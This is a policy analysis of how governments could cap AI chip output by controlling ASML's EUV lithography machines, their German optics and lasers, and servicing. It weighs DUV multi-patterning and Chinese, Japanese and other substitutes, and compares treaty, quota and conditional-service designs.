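Past disputes suggest that American pressure is strong but does not always succeed. The Dutch government stopped the 2019 EUV sale and later restricted immersion scanners. But it has still not banned servicing in China, even though Washington sent a delegation in April 2024 to press for tighter controls (Fortune, 2024). ASML's machines also give the EU bargaining power, because Intel's fabs and TSMC's Arizona fabs need them. The Dutch cabinet is already involving Brussels in the MATCH Act dispute, according to DutchReview's *Dutch cabinet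 goes all in to block US law that threatens ASML*. The EU would have more bargaining power than the Netherlands alone if its members agreed on a limit.

### German optics and lasers

Germany could limit the number of new EUV machines by restricting the supply of Zeiss's mirrors or TRUMPF's lasers. If Zeiss delivered half as many sets of mirrors, ASML could build only half as many machines once it ran out of spare mirrors.

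Germany has less legal control over EUV exports than its industrial role suggests. Zeiss normally needs no licence to send its mirrors to ASML in Veldhoven, because they stay inside the EU. Germany can require a licence for some goods that will later leave the EU, but not if a company in the receiving EU country works on them first. ASML builds the mirrors into a scanner, so this power probably doesn't apply. To block these shipments, the German government would have to rely on the public security exception in the EU treaties and defend it in court. It has more control over specially designed laser parts that TRUMPF sends directly to customers outside the EU.

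The EU could present a German ration, unlike an American one, as a European decision, because it would limit machines for every destination without relying on American law. Washington might still oppose it, and Germany depends on the United States for much of its defence.

### Blocking supply and compelling it

Any of these three governments can stop production of EUV machines, but none can produce the machines alone. If the Dutch government refused to license a machine for Arizona, Washington could use American law to stop ASML from selling it elsewhere, but not to make ASML deliver it. Washington would have to persuade the Dutch government to grant the license.

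The United States has more power over plants on its own soil. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, presidents have required companies to fill government orders first. A president could use such a law to make the San Diego plant supply droplet generators to American fabs before anyone else, and perhaps to take control of ASML's American depots. That would help machines already in the United States run longer if the Netherlands withdrew support, but they would still depend on Germany for mirrors and lasers.

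The Nexperia dispute showed that controlling a company may achieve little when its production crosses borders. The Dutch government had power over the company's major decisions but could not make the factory in China deliver chips after China blocked their export. An American president who took over ASML's plants in San Diego and Wilton would face the same difficulty with the company's Veldhoven site and with Zeiss, its optics supplier.

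## Substitutes that denial would encourage

Limiting access to ASML's EUV machines gives every chipmaker a reason to find another way to print fine layers. DUV multi-patterning already works. A second maker of EUV machines would take much longer to appear, and most rival light sources and printing methods are still in the laboratory.

### Building a fine layer with DUV

The narrowest metal wires in TSMC's 5-nanometre process repeat every 28 nanometres, too close together for an immersion scanner to print directly. A fab can instead print lines four times as far apart and coat them with a thin film. It etches the film off the flat surfaces and then removes the original lines, which leaves a thin wall where each side of a line used to be. This turns each line into two, and repeating the process makes four, at the required spacing.

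The scanner only has to print 56-nanometre-wide lines that repeat every 112 nanometres. By the Rayleigh criterion, that requires a k₁ of 56 × 1.35 / 193, or 0.39, well above the physical limit of 0.25. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* used this arithmetic in early 2023 to argue that a fab could make 5-nanometre chips without EUV.

This method produces only parallel lines, so the fab needs further exposures to cut them into useful shapes. A simpler method splits the pattern across several masks, then prints and etches each part in turn. The most demanding metal layers of a 7-nanometre chip take three immersion exposures this way, compared with one using EUV, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning EUV*. Each exposure has to line up with the ones before it.

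The main cost of using DUV in place of EUV is the chips lost to defects, rather than scanner time. *Cost modeling 22nm pitch patterning approaches* (2018) found that the two methods would cost about the same per wafer if no chips were lost to defects. EUV was cheaper overall because it lost fewer chips and took less time. According to the American Enterprise Institute, SMIC's DUV-only 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's equivalent and has yields as low as 20 percent. If the cost figure is per wafer and TSMC's yield is 70 percent, each working SMIC chip costs about five times as much at the 20 percent yield.

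Defects lower yields most for large AI processors. SMIC has made a phone processor, the Kirin 9030, on its newest DUV process, but TechInsights expects low yields for the much larger chips that data centres use (*Can China even build data center AI chips?*, 2026). If defects occur at random and 70 percent of 100-square-millimetre chips work, only 0.7⁸, or about 6 percent, of 800-square-millimetre chips will. Designers can reduce the loss by using several smaller dies or by switching off the defective part of a large one.

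Engineers disagree about how advanced a process DUV is practical for. Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi-Patterning EUV Vs. High-NA EUV* calls it too unwieldy and expensive at 5 nanometres. The blogger chentfred argues in *Exploring Grid-Assisted Multipatterning Scenarios for 10A-14A Nodes* that two extra DUV masks can be better than one EUV mask for some layers, even in processes more advanced than today's. Cost would matter less under a limit, because a chipmaker that couldn't get an EUV machine would be choosing between using DUV and making no extra chips.

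### How much DUV scanners could make

The American Enterprise Institute estimates that the immersion scanners Chinese fabs bought in 2024 could support several million 7-nanometre wafers a year. ASML shipped 129 immersion scanners that year, and the institute assumes that 70 percent, or about 90, went to China. Running around the clock at 275 wafers an hour, each could make at most 2.4 million exposures a year. A 7-nanometre chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, and a fab using DUV has to repeat the dozen or so most critical ones two to four times. The institute therefore assumes that a Chinese fab uses one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV.

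That is close to the theoretical maximum. Ninety machines could make 216 million exposures, enough for 6.4 million wafers if the immersion scanners did only the 34 steps that ASML counts for a 7-nanometre chip without EUV. If they did every lithography step, the total would be about two million wafers. In 2023, SemiAnalysis expected less, well over 100,000 wafers a month, or 1.2 million a year, from the more than 100 DUV machines that SMIC then had.

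Actual Chinese output is far smaller than either estimate. Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million processor dies, which would take only 125,000 wafers even at a 20 percent yield, with 64 dies on a wafer. Many of the scanners make ordinary chips, and the institute names memory and packaging as further bottlenecks. The institute uses the calculation to argue for tighter controls on DUV sales and servicing in China, so it had a reason to stress what the machines could do. The estimate is still evidence that a shortage of scanners is not what limits Huawei's output.

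A worldwide limit on EUV alone would push TSMC, Samsung and Intel towards DUV too, and they would probably get better yields than SMIC. TSMC was already making 7-nanometre chips with immersion scanners in 2018. ASML planned capacity for about 130 immersion scanners in 2026 and 30 percent more, or about 170, in 2027. A scanner running at 275 wafers an hour for 75 percent of the year makes 1.8 million exposures. Where three of these replace one EUV exposure, the scanner can replace about 600,000 EUV exposures a year, almost the same number that Patel expects an average EUV machine to make.

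The immersion scanner is also much cheaper, at nearly $90 million, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Chipmakers would spend part of that saving on the extra etching and deposition machines that multi-patterning needs, and on cleanroom space for them.

New EUV machines are faster than the average one in use, so replacing the 85 planned for 2027 would take 85 to 110 immersion scanners, or half to two-thirds of ASML's planned output of them. Most of those scanners are meant for coarser layers and ordinary chips, but halting EUV would also delay some of the new fabs that were going to use them, which would free scanners for multi-patterning. The resulting chips would be of the 7- or 5-nanometre generation, with less computing power per wafer and per watt.

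This gap is wide enough that a lasting limit on EUV would also require a limit on immersion scanners. That would do much more harm to the rest of the economy, because those scanners print many chips unrelated to AI.

Chipmakers could also use fewer EUV exposures without switching to DUV. The American toolmaker Applied Materials has a machine that reshapes a printed pattern, so that some layers need one EUV exposure instead of two. The company estimates that this saves about $50 per wafer for each such layer, according to SemiAnalysis. A limit on EUV would make the freed scanner time worth much more.

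### China's DUV scanners

Until recently Chinese chipmakers depended on foreign immersion scanners. The 7-nanometre chips that China publicised were made on ASML machines that fabs had stockpiled, according to *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* from the Washington think tank CSIS. In July 2026, Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* reported that the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna had started making immersion scanners and planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Two days later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* reported that the first five had reached fabs for testing.

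The machines print 28-nanometre-class chips in single exposures and could in theory reach 7 nanometres with multi-patterning. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that nobody has published their speed or alignment accuracy, and that delays in getting Japanese components limited production in 2026 to about five machines. Aishengna took over engineers from Yuliangsheng, a company linked to Huawei. Stanciuc's *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (2026) reports that Yuliangsheng's scanner has Zeiss lenses, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Export controls could therefore still slow production of these machines.

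The older Chinese toolmaker SMEE claimed in November that more than 90 percent of the key components in its newest chipmaking scanners were Chinese, and that the machines were moving into volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). Until recently, SMEE's best production model was a 90-nanometre scanner without immersion, so the claim may not be about immersion machines.

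Forecasts for the Chinese machines differ partly because they predict different milestones. TrendForce reported that UBS expects China to produce immersion scanners in high volume within two to five years. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts large-scale 7-nanometre chip production on Chinese scanners between 2032 and 2038. Both forecasts could be right, because a scanner can be in volume production for years before a fab uses it for the hardest layers of a chip.

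### China's EUV prototype

In early 2025 a government project in Shenzhen finished a prototype EUV machine that fills nearly a whole factory floor. Former ASML engineers built it by reverse engineering, using parts from old ASML machines and from Nikon and Canon, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). It has produced EUV light but no working chips. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. The optics are the main weakness because the team has struggled to get mirrors comparable to Zeiss's.

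By autumn 2026 there was still no public evidence of a working chip. In October Richard Yu, head of Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). The same month Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, showed a 15-watt EUV light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) described the source as three to five years from mass production.

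ASML's sources produce about 600 watts, 40 times as much as the 15-watt source. If an ASML scanner rated at 220 wafers an hour spends half its time exposing wafers, a 15-watt source would slow it to about 11 wafers an hour. A group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts with another kind of source, which would allow about 63 wafers an hour. Either source would also have to run reliably for months, and neither the Harbin group nor the group with the 15-watt source has published evidence that its source can.

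Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that announcements like these are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. He said in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) that the South Korean company Esol could claim a similar breakthrough, because it has printed a pattern with its own EUV source. Esol makes sources for inspection equipment, and its result means little for mass production.

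AI Futures Project based its EUV forecast on ASML's history. The industry took 23 years from the founding of the American consortium in 1997 to TSMC's 5-nanometre production with EUV in 2020. The same interval would end in 2038 if China's effort began in 2015, or in 2044 if it began in 2021. The group also compared the Shenzhen prototype with the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008, which gives a date between 2037 and 2039.

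These dates rest on a single company's experience. China knows which approaches worked, so it can skip mistakes such as ASML's early use of xenon instead of tin. It can also hire former ASML staff, spend state money without expecting a profit, and use AI for software, simulation and research, none of which the dates reflect. But its suppliers of optics and photoresist are much weaker than ASML's were. AI could speed up design considerably, though engineers would still have to polish mirrors and test machines in fabs. The middle or late 2030s seem more likely than the 2040s.

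A worldwide limit would make China's project to build its own EUV machines more valuable. It would create customers abroad for those machines, though it would not add to China's own need for them, because China already can't buy EUV machines. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that China's advanced chip capacity is only 1 to 2 percent of that of the United States and its partners. If American and partner fabs stopped growing, that percentage would rise with every machine China built.

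### A second EUV maker outside China

Under a worldwide limit, a new EUV maker would most likely emerge in Japan. Nikon and Canon have worked on EUV, and Japanese companies already supply most of the world's photoresist. TSMC, Samsung and Intel could pay for development, as they once did for ASML, and test the machines in fabs that have used EUV for years. They could also let the newcomer study their ASML machines.

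ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. A well-funded Japanese company copying a known design might take 8 to 12. Zeiss could shorten that by several years by supplying the mirrors, but Germany would probably not allow this if it had agreed to the limit. Japan could also join the limit and forbid its companies to take part in such an effort.

### New light sources and printing methods

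xLight, an American company, wants to make EUV light with a particle accelerator and pipe it to ASML scanners in the same fab. Chipmakers would still need ASML's scanners and Zeiss's mirrors, so xLight can't break the monopoly on its own. But its source would have no tin droplets, and so no droplet generators to wear out. If it worked, it would both speed up existing machines and weaken the effect of withholding parts. xLight is based in the United States, so Washington could control its exports.

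Tsinghua University in Beijing is working on another accelerator source, which would need a ring 100 to 150 metres around. The project has reportedly received money for a test site, but Tom's Hardware still calls it academic.

Substrate, another American company, is trying to build complete lithography machines that use X-rays. AI Futures Project considers this more speculative than xLight's plan. A company that prints fine lines in a laboratory still has to show that it can align dozens of layers on thousands of wafers.

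Canon offers a different method, nanoimprint, which presses a patterned stamp into liquid resist and hardens the resist with ultraviolet light. Canon put a machine for chipmaking on sale in 2023 and delivered one to a research consortium in Texas the following year. The method needs no EUV source or mirrors. But the stamp touches the wafer, so a trapped particle can damage the stamp, which then repeats the defect in every field it prints. Memory chips have spare cells and so tolerate defects better than processors do, which makes memory makers the more likely first customers.

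The table gives rough estimates of how long each route would take to reach meaningful volume if EUV shipments stopped worldwide in January 2027. Meaningful volume means replacing a tenth of the work of today's EUV machines, or about 23 million EUV exposures a year. Doing this with DUV would take about 38 extra immersion scanners, less than a quarter of ASML's planned output for 2027.

| Route | Years to meaningful volume | What would reveal progress |
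|---|---|---|
| DUV multi-patterning, 7 nm chips | 1–2 | Large orders for immersion scanners together with etching and deposition machines |
| DUV multi-patterning, 5 nm chips | 2–4 | Large AI processors on sale in quantity |
| Chinese immersion scanners | 4–9 | Delivery of the 20 planned for 2027; production wafers with published yields |
| Chinese EUV machines | 8–15 | A first exposed wafer, then a source of several hundred watts running for months |
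| Japanese EUV machines | 8–12 | Development money from chipmakers; a supplier of mirrors |
| xLight's source | 5–10 | An ASML scanner exposing production wafers with it |
| Canon's nanoimprint | 4–8, for memory | Repeat orders from a memory maker |
| Substrate's X-ray machines | Over 10, if they work | Working chips from a customer's fab |

The first two rows are the most certain, because fabs have already made such chips. For the other routes, machines running in a customer's fab are much better evidence than a company's announcement.

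### What China did after 2019

China's response to losing access to EUV machines is the best available test of how far denial encourages substitutes. In 2019, the year American pressure stopped the first EUV sale, China began offering semiconductor experts abroad signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000, Reuters found. The combined revenue of China's five largest chip toolmakers has risen 473 percent since then, according to Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*. Chinese fabs bought 35 percent of their equipment from Chinese suppliers in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier. Some of the revenue growth came from a boom in fab construction, but the rising share shows that fabs were also switching to Chinese suppliers.

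China would have tried to build its own scanners even without export controls. SMEE was founded in 2002, when a state programme gave it the task of developing a DUV scanner. A second programme followed in 2008, and a national plan made EUV a goal in 2015.

Export controls created customers for Chinese toolmakers. SMEE had a prototype of its 90-nanometre scanner in 2011 but hardly sold any, because Chinese fabs could buy better machines from ASML. Once the fabs feared losing their foreign suppliers, they began testing Chinese tools they would once have rejected. Nikkei Asia reports that SMIC and the memory maker CXMT accepted significantly lower yields to do so. Huawei began supporting toolmakers after it lost access to TSMC in September 2020, which is why AI Futures Project gives 2021 as one possible start for China's serious work on EUV.

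Chinese suppliers' shares of different equipment markets are consistent with the idea that denial encourages substitutes. Chinese companies supply more than 40 percent of the etching and deposition tools that Chinese fabs buy, which American export controls heavily restrict. They supply only 18 percent of the lithography equipment, mostly for older chips and packaging, and fabs could still buy many of ASML's immersion scanners. But lithography is also the hardest step to copy, so the comparison doesn't prove that denial caused the gap.

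China would most likely have built advanced scanners eventually, and denial probably led it to build them several years sooner. Denial also held China back in the meantime. Seven years after the blocked sale, China is not known to have made any chips with an EUV machine of its own, and people involved in the Shenzhen project told Reuters that export restrictions had slowed China's progress for years.

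As with a withdrawal of service, the incentive to develop substitutes would probably be stronger under a worldwide limit, because TSMC, Samsung and Intel have no plan to replace ASML themselves. How much they would invest would depend on how long they expected the limit to last. A new EUV maker would spend billions of euros over roughly a decade before it earned anything. If investors believed ASML could sell freely again in three years, few would take that risk, because ASML would return with better machines. An open-ended limit would make the investment much more attractive. Even a short limit could start some projects that outlasted it, since chipmakers would have learned that governments were willing to cut them off.

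If the limit lasted only a few years, the main substitute for EUV would be DUV machines. A limit meant to last 15 years would also have to stop new EUV makers from getting mirrors, lasers and engineers. It would need China's agreement too, because China's EUV project depends less each year on anything other governments can withhold.

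## Proposals to use these levers for AI safety

Most published plans to restrain AI through its hardware focus on the chips and treat the machines that make them as one item in a longer list. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed plan, a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead together from the start. The researchers, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group, want to stop anyone from building AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would ban the largest training runs and put nearly all AI chips in monitored data centres.

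### Treaties and moratoriums

Under Article VI of the draft, an international technical body would monitor the factories that make AI chips and track each new chip until it reached a declared data centre. Any factory that the body couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty's executive council, whose only initial members would be the United States and China, could also cap the number of AI chips the world makes each year. The cap would allow for replacing old chips and for modest growth, but would keep any country from building up enough chips to leave the treaty and quickly develop a superintelligence. The notes suggest starting with high-bandwidth memory, processors and packaging, "along with key inputs such as EUV lithography machines".

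Under the draft, members could normally sell each other AI chips, but each sale of chipmaking equipment would need the whole council's consent. Scher and colleagues justify the stricter rule for equipment by arguing that an AI chip is useful for a few years, whereas a chip factory could keep producing chips for many years after its country left the treaty.

Under this rule, ASML could not ship an EUV machine to TSMC if Washington and Beijing disagreed about it, so a lasting deadlock could stop EUV sales altogether. The Netherlands would have no vote unless the council admitted it. The draft also lets members trade freely in equipment for advanced chips that are not for AI, but an EUV scanner can be used to make both AI and non-AI chips. A still unwritten annex would have to specify which rule applies. Article VI does not mention servicing or spare parts.

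If monitoring proved impossible, the fallback would be a ban on all new AI chips. Scher and colleagues would rather avoid this, because the world would lose the benefit of the chips' permitted uses. A ban would also require some inspection to confirm that fabs were not making AI chips.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, centres its plan on such a ban, which it calls a Chip Production Moratorium. The chips come from a few dozen advanced fabs, which are large, expensive and fragile. Rival countries could confirm from satellite images and electricity use that a fab had shut down. As a last resort, one country might impose the moratorium alone. Few governments could attempt this, but one able to cut off ASML's parts or light sources would be among them.

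Barnett and colleagues also list controls on EUV machines and other chipmaking inputs among the means of halting dangerous AI work. They give these controls a medium grade for technological readiness, meaning that governments would need significant effort to put them into practice. Inspections of working fabs get the same grade, while verifiable fab shutdowns get a high one. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates equipment restrictions as usable now because EUV export controls are already in force. The ratings probably differ because governments have years of practice in refusing machines to one country but none in limiting everyone's output.

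Ansari also explains that equipment controls might be useful early because they could start sooner than meters inside AI chips. The meters could help a treaty body check how much computing the chips do, but they would take up to four years to develop and another four to spread widely. Equipment controls would become less effective if more companies learned to make advanced chips.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would check how each country regulates the most advanced AI. Members would refuse to export large quantities of top AI chips, or the very advanced equipment for making them, to countries that failed the check, until they complied. Belfield expects the threat to work because chips go out of date within a few years, so a country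 couldn't rely on a stockpile for long. Only five governments would have to take part: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

The agreement would decide which countries get chips without limiting how many the world makes, so if every country complied, output could grow as fast as ASML could build machines. Top AI chips probably take up between a quarter and two-fifths of EUV capacity. Belfield presents the target as very small, citing an estimate that these chips made up less than 1 percent of chips from the most advanced processes. Their share of EUV capacity is far larger because each chip is big and comes with stacks of memory, and because orders have grown enormously since Belfield wrote.

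In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that only two included export controls on fab equipment. Those two were also the only ones with caps on chip production. One is the draft by Scher and colleagues. The other, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, would regulate chip production the way governments regulate drug manufacturing, according to Ansari. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that governments could halt production if they had to, since the world has only a handful of advanced fabs, packaging plants, memory makers and EUV suppliers. They deliberately left out legal, commercial and political obstacles, so their judgement covers only whether governments could find and stop the factories.

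### The Volkskrant proposal and a reply

In a 2026 opinion article in the Dutch daily De Volkskrant, Otto Barten, who works at the Existential Risk Observatory, and Kritika Maheshwari also proposed that ASML should sell its most advanced scanners only to organisations that uphold the rule of law and whose work on AI is safe, peaceful, sustainable and under democratic control. Their main target was Elon Musk's Terafab. Van Gerven (2026), in *You can’t address AI’s risks by banning ASML’s exports*, replied that their concerns were justified but that only international agreements could put meaningful limits on AI.

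The condition fits Terafab better than it fits ASML's existing customers. Musk's companies develop AI themselves, so a government could judge how they do it. TSMC makes chips for hundreds of other companies and trains no leading AI models. To apply the condition to TSMC, the government would have to require TSMC to screen its customers, and Nvidia would then have to screen the companies that buy its accelerators.

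Refusing Terafab would also do little to reduce the world's chip output. ASML can't meet demand, so a machine withheld from Terafab would go to another chipmaker, and Musk could order chips from that company instead. Output would fall only if the government also capped ASML's total sales. The proposal could still change who controls the new capacity, which may be enough for someone who mainly worries about one man owning a very large share of the world's computing power.

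Van Gerven's objection is a strong argument against the Netherlands acting alone, because the Dutch government would need the EU to restrict shipments to American buyers, and the US could retaliate by withholding light sources. It is a weaker argument against any use of ASML as leverage, because an international agreement needs a penalty for members that break it, and refusing them machines or parts could be that penalty.

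ASML is unlikely to impose such conditions by choice. It wants Terafab's business (James, *Disgruntled ASML employees threaten to boycott Elon Musk conference appearance*, 2026), and in June 2026 it confirmed that it had invited Musk to speak by video at a closed technology conference (NL Times, *ASML invites Elon Musk to internal tech event, prompting employee backlash*, 2026). Some employees objected, but to Musk's politics rather than to the chips.

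The Dutch commentator Arend Jan Boekestijn wants to use the same lever for a different purpose. He proposes that Europe stop supplying ASML machines to the United States unless Europeans get access to advanced American AI models (Boekestijn (2026), in *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS*). He was reacting to Washington's decision in June to temporarily withhold two Anthropic models from the rest of the world. Such a bargain would spread advanced AI further and make it harder for Europe to convince anyone that a later restriction was about safety.

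### Five designs compared

Governments could use their power over ASML in at least five ways:

- a shipment quota, which caps the number of new machines;
- a throughput quota, which caps the rated wafers an hour that new machines and upgrades add together;
- a freeze on upgrades, while sales of new machines continue;
- conditional service, in which ASML maintains a fab's machines only while the fab keeps to an agreed output;
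- full withdrawal of parts, engineers and remote help.

The table compares them, using the earlier model of EUV capacity for the quotas and the freeze. The shipment quota allows 65 machines a year. The throughput quota allows new capacity of 13,500 wafers per hour each year, about what the 65 machines shipped in 2026 will add. The percentages show how much lower capacity would be than with no limit if each policy started in January 2027.

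| Design | Speed | Depth | Reversibility | Spares non-AI chips? | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipment quota | 5% after one year | 22% by end of 2030 | Good, but suppliers need time to expand again | No | Very easy |
| Throughput quota | 11% after one year | 37% by end of 2030 | Good, with the same delay | No | Fairly easy |
| Upgrade freeze | 4% after one year | 11% by end of 2030 | Very good | No | Moderate |
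| Conditional service | Weeks or months, depending on spares | Depends on the agreed output | Good if interruptions are short | Largely, if inspectors count AI wafers separately | Hard |
| Full withdrawal | Half of capacity lost in two months to a year | Nearly total | Poor | No | Easy to see that support has stopped |

Both quotas start from ASML's 2026 deliveries, but the throughput quota cuts capacity by much more because it also covers upgrades and gains in machine speed. Inspectors can count new machines as they leave Veldhoven, but to enforce a throughput quota they would also need ASML's records of every upgrade.

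An upgrade freeze does little on its own and is more useful as part of a halt on shipments. Inspectors would easily notice a new light source, but a software change that makes a scanner slightly faster would be harder to spot. Article VIII of Scher and colleagues' draft goes further than a freeze by restricting research into better ways of making AI chips, which could prevent ASML from developing faster machines.

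Four of the five designs can't avoid reducing the supply of ordinary chips, because the same EUV machines print them and AI companies can outbid most other buyers. Licensing new scanners only for ordinary chips wouldn't solve this by itself, because a fab could put its phone chips on the new scanners and move AI chips onto the old ones. To prevent that, inspectors would have to check what the whole fab makes, and the government could then limit AI chips directly.

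Full withdrawal reduces output the most and is the hardest to reverse. By the time governments lifted it, fabs would have stripped some machines for parts, ASML's engineers would have found other jobs, and suppliers would have closed production lines. Governments could use full withdrawal to stop chip production in an emergency, but not to hold output at a chosen level.

### Conditional service, step by step

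Nobody appears to have published a proposal to make ASML's service depend on a fab's output. Belfield's agreement is reversible in the same way, but it applies to countries rather than individual fabs, and to sales rather than service. The closest argument about servicing concerns only China. CNAS's *Dutch Export Controls Don’t Go Far Enough on China* (2026) argues that ASML undermines the Netherlands' own security by still selling to and servicing Chinese fabs.

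Suppose a fab has 40 EUV machines and makes processors that need 20 EUV exposures per wafer. At the speed Patel assumes, the fab can process about 98,000 wafers a month. An agreement limits it to starting 30,000 wafers of AI processors a month, with no limit on other wafers. Its managers decide to start 36,000 AI wafers a month instead.

Inspectors can't tell from the scanner alone what a chip is for, but every chip design needs its own masks. To detect overproduction, they could register each set of masks and count the wafers exposed with it. They should count at the first EUV exposure. A wafer can take six months to finish, so if they counted finished wafers, the fab could overproduce for months before anyone noticed.

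Scher and colleagues say in their draft that today's AI chips are easy to recognise by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, but they also concede that no sharp line separates AI chips from others. A chipmaker with a reason to cheat could make its processor harder to identify by splitting it into smaller dies or presenting it as a graphics chip. Inspectors would need to see the designs, which chipmakers guard closely, and the list of what counts as an AI chip would need regular revision.

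In this example, inspectors report at the end of the month that the fab is 6,000 wafers over the limit. Governments then suspend ASML's permission to send the fab parts. The agreement lets the fab keep one month's supply of droplet generators, which is about 42 if each lasts about 700 hours, as they did in 2019.

| Days after deliveries stop | Spare generators left | Machines working | Wafers the fab can process, at a monthly rate |
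|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 40 | 98,000 |
| 31 | 0 | 40 | 98,000 |
| 45 | 0 | 20 | 49,000 |
| 49 | 0 | 15 | 36,000 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fab loses no output in the first month, then all of it during the second. If its managers prioritized AI chips, AI wafer output would not fall until about day 49, when those chips would need all the remaining machines' capacity. Until then, phone and computer makers would bear the shortage. The embargo therefore works mainly as a financial penalty and only later as a physical limit. It spares ordinary chips as long as the fab expects the penalty and obeys.

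The managers could also profit from this rule by overproducing until the spares were nearly gone and then complying. Counting the month before the inspectors reported, they would have made 12,000 extra AI wafers, enough for about 264,000 accelerators, without losing a machine. To prevent this, the agreement could require the fab to offset the excess by producing less afterward. ASML would resume deliveries once the fab had cut its AI wafers to 27,000 a month, and would continue them only if the fab stayed at that level for four months.

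The limit on spare parts matters as much as the inspections. With six months of generators in stock, the same fab could make 42,000 extra AI wafers before its first machine stopped. Generators that last longer than they did in 2019 would have a similar effect. Inspectors would therefore have to count both wafers and spare parts, including parts the fab had reconditioned itself.

Recovery would be quick if the fab gave in early, because a machine that stopped only for lack of a droplet generator needs much less work than one the fab has stripped. After several months without support, conditional service would be as hard to reverse as full withdrawal.

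### Whether anyone would believe the threat

A penalty deters a fab only if its managers expect governments to carry it out. Suppose an AI wafer earns the fab twice the profit of an ordinary one. If the fab resisted the embargo until all its machines had stopped, it would lose roughly the profit on 50,000 ordinary wafers, compared with obeying from the start. If governments gave way instead, it could keep making 6,000 extra AI wafers a month in place of ordinary ones, which over a year would add the profit on 72,000 ordinary wafers.

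The managers would gain on average by resisting if they put the chance of a full embargo below 72 / (72 + 50), or about 60 percent. If they expected the government to keep the fab idle for one more month, the possible loss would rise to 178,000 wafers' profit and the threshold would fall to about 30 percent. They might therefore comply even if they saw only about a 50 percent chance of a full embargo, as long as the government seemed willing to keep the fab idle for the extra month.

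Full withdrawal would hurt each fab more, but governments would be far less likely to carry it out because it would cut off the world's supply of phone, car and server chips as well as AI chips. Zafar reported that the United States buys 80 percent of advanced chips, so American companies would suffer most. Boekestijn's threat, by contrast, would have little effect. American fabs take only a small share of ASML's machines, and withholding those machines would hardly affect the Taiwanese fabs that make most American AI chips.

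The reported plan to disable TSMC's machines if China invaded Taiwan is a poor guide to using these levers for AI safety. OECD's *ASML Can Remotely Disable EUV Lithography to Cripple TSMC* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, describes the plan as a deterrent that would do major harm if used. In an invasion, Western governments would be destroying something they were about to lose, whereas disabling a fab because it made too many AI chips would mean giving up chips they still wanted.

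Governments could make conditional service more believable in several ways. They could act against one fab at a time, so that its customers could turn to other fabs. They could agree on the penalty in advance and have it start automatically when inspectors reported a breach, unless a majority voted to stop it. They could also begin by delaying a few deliveries, which would do little harm and would show the fab that the governments meant what they had said. None of this would help if the fab's own government took its side, seized the local parts depot and closed the country to inspectors.

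The cost to ASML varies just as widely. Halting sales of all new EUV machines would cost it almost €20 billion in 2027, assuming 85 machines at about €230 million each. Suspending parts and service for a month at a fab with 40 of the world's 385 machines would cost it at most about €130 million, based on ASML's forecast of €3.7 billion in service and upgrade revenue for the last quarter of 2026. If the threat alone worked, ASML would lose almost nothing.

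Losing customers' trust could cost ASML more than the lost sales. Any chipmaker that saw a competitor lose its parts deliveries would want larger stocks, its own repair staff and eventually another supplier. ASML already opposes much narrower limits. In October Dassen criticised the American bill to restrict sales to China and hoped politicians would see after the midterm elections that it was a bad idea, according to Nieuws.nl's *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod* (2026). Governments could reduce the damage by making the decision themselves and writing the rules into every service contract, so that customers would blame the agreement rather than ASML. They might also have to compensate ASML for suspended service.

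### AI chips that already exist

None of the five designs affects chips already in data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. Of the rest, hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

Barnett and colleagues argue that governing existing chips would help but might not be necessary. They say the hardware for dangerous AI may not exist yet, and that a moratorium could delay such AI by decades if it began soon enough. They wrote this in July 2025 and cited a forecast that AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. If growth has kept to that pace, the world now has about five times as much as it had then. Their argument has weakened with every month of chip production, and also as better algorithms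 let developers get more from the same chips.

Existing chips would take years to wear out. If the world's AI computing power grows tenfold every two years, only about a tenth of it is more than two years old. Assuming chips last five years, nine-tenths of the total would still work three years after production stopped, and about two-thirds after four. Limits on EUV act even more slowly, because fabs would keep making AI chips.

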